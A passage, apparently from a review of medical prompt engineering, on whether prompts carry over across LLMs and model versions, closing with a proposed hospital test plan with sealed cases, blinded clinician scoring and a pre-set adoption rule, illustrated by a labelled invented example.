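The borrowed prompt gained an average of 2.2 points, compared with 5.8 for a prompt made for Qwen. Most of the 2.2 points came from consolidation, and the benefit for cardiomegaly almost disappeared. An average may therefore not show whether a prompt carries over for each disease.

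A prompt can also work less well on a new version of the same model. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept their prompts, the score fell from 61.0% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. They attribute the drop to having tuned the prompts to the older model's style. When they gave the newer model whole conversations instead of only the last message, it scored 66.0%, and they conclude that it handles follow-up questions much better than the older one. But they don't report a score for the older model with whole conversations, so the gain could come entirely from the extra text.

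The broadest comparison of model generations comes from programming. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested prompting methods on 218 coding tasks with older and newer models from three families. Newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts than older ones did, and sometimes lost accuracy, while Qwen models still benefited substantially from worked examples. Procedure prompts may likewise become less useful as models learn to reason unprompted, but the medical evidence for this comes mostly from comparing different studies.

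A model's starting score does not reliably predict how much it will gain. *MedicalRSI* (November 2026) studied harnesses, the instructions and tools that surround a model, for clinical workflows. When GPT-6.1 Sol wrote harnesses based on each model's own mistakes, a model that had started at 65.0 gained 10.7 points, while one that had started at 62.8 gained 0.7. Unlike MDIA, this study also tested its system on workflows not used in training.

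### A test plan for a hospital

The following plan is a proposal derived from these studies and the controls described earlier. It would suit a hospital or an outside evaluator.

| Part of the plan | What to do |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Run the baseline twice, the clinician prompt, a reworded clinician prompt with the same meaning, and a length-matched control. |
| Original cases | Use about 900 questions like those in the published experiment. |
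| Local cases | Use about 900 recent cases in the words that patients or staff would type, with urgent and routine cases in their usual proportions. |
| Reworded cases | Rewrite some local cases, and keep those on which clinicians who see only one version reach the same majority verdict. |
| Sealed cases | Before anyone edits the prompt, set aside the local cases that will decide the result. |
| Repeats | Run each prompt three times per case in fresh conversations, and take the majority answer. |
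| Scoring | Have clinicians mark replies without knowing the prompt, and count refusals, missed emergencies and false alarms separately. |

If the clinician prompt names a specialty, the specialty must be chosen using only what is known on arrival. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* describes one way to do this, using a program that reads the question and picks one of 38 roles.

The evaluator should write down the decision rule before seeing any results:

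1. Adopt the prompt only if it beats both the baseline and the length-matched control on the sealed cases, with 95% intervals that exclude zero.
2. Reject it if missed emergencies or false alarms rise by more than a limit that clinicians set in advance, even if accuracy improves.
3. Limit its use to the wording and types of case on which it passed.
4. Repeat the test on the sealed cases whenever the model changes, with a new baseline.

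Suppose the prompt corrects 60 answers and spoils 30 on 900 sealed hospital cases. These numbers are invented, but Sadanandan and Behzadan reported paired counts of this kind for chain of thought. The gain is 3.3 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.4. On 900 exam questions, the prompt corrects 72 answers and spoils 18, a gain of 6.0 points. D, the hospital gain minus the exam gain, is then −2.7 points, with an interval from −5.6 to +0.2, so the benefit may well be smaller in the hospital than on the exam. The prompt still passes the comparison with the baseline, because the hospital only needs it to help its own patients, even if it helps less than it did on the exam.
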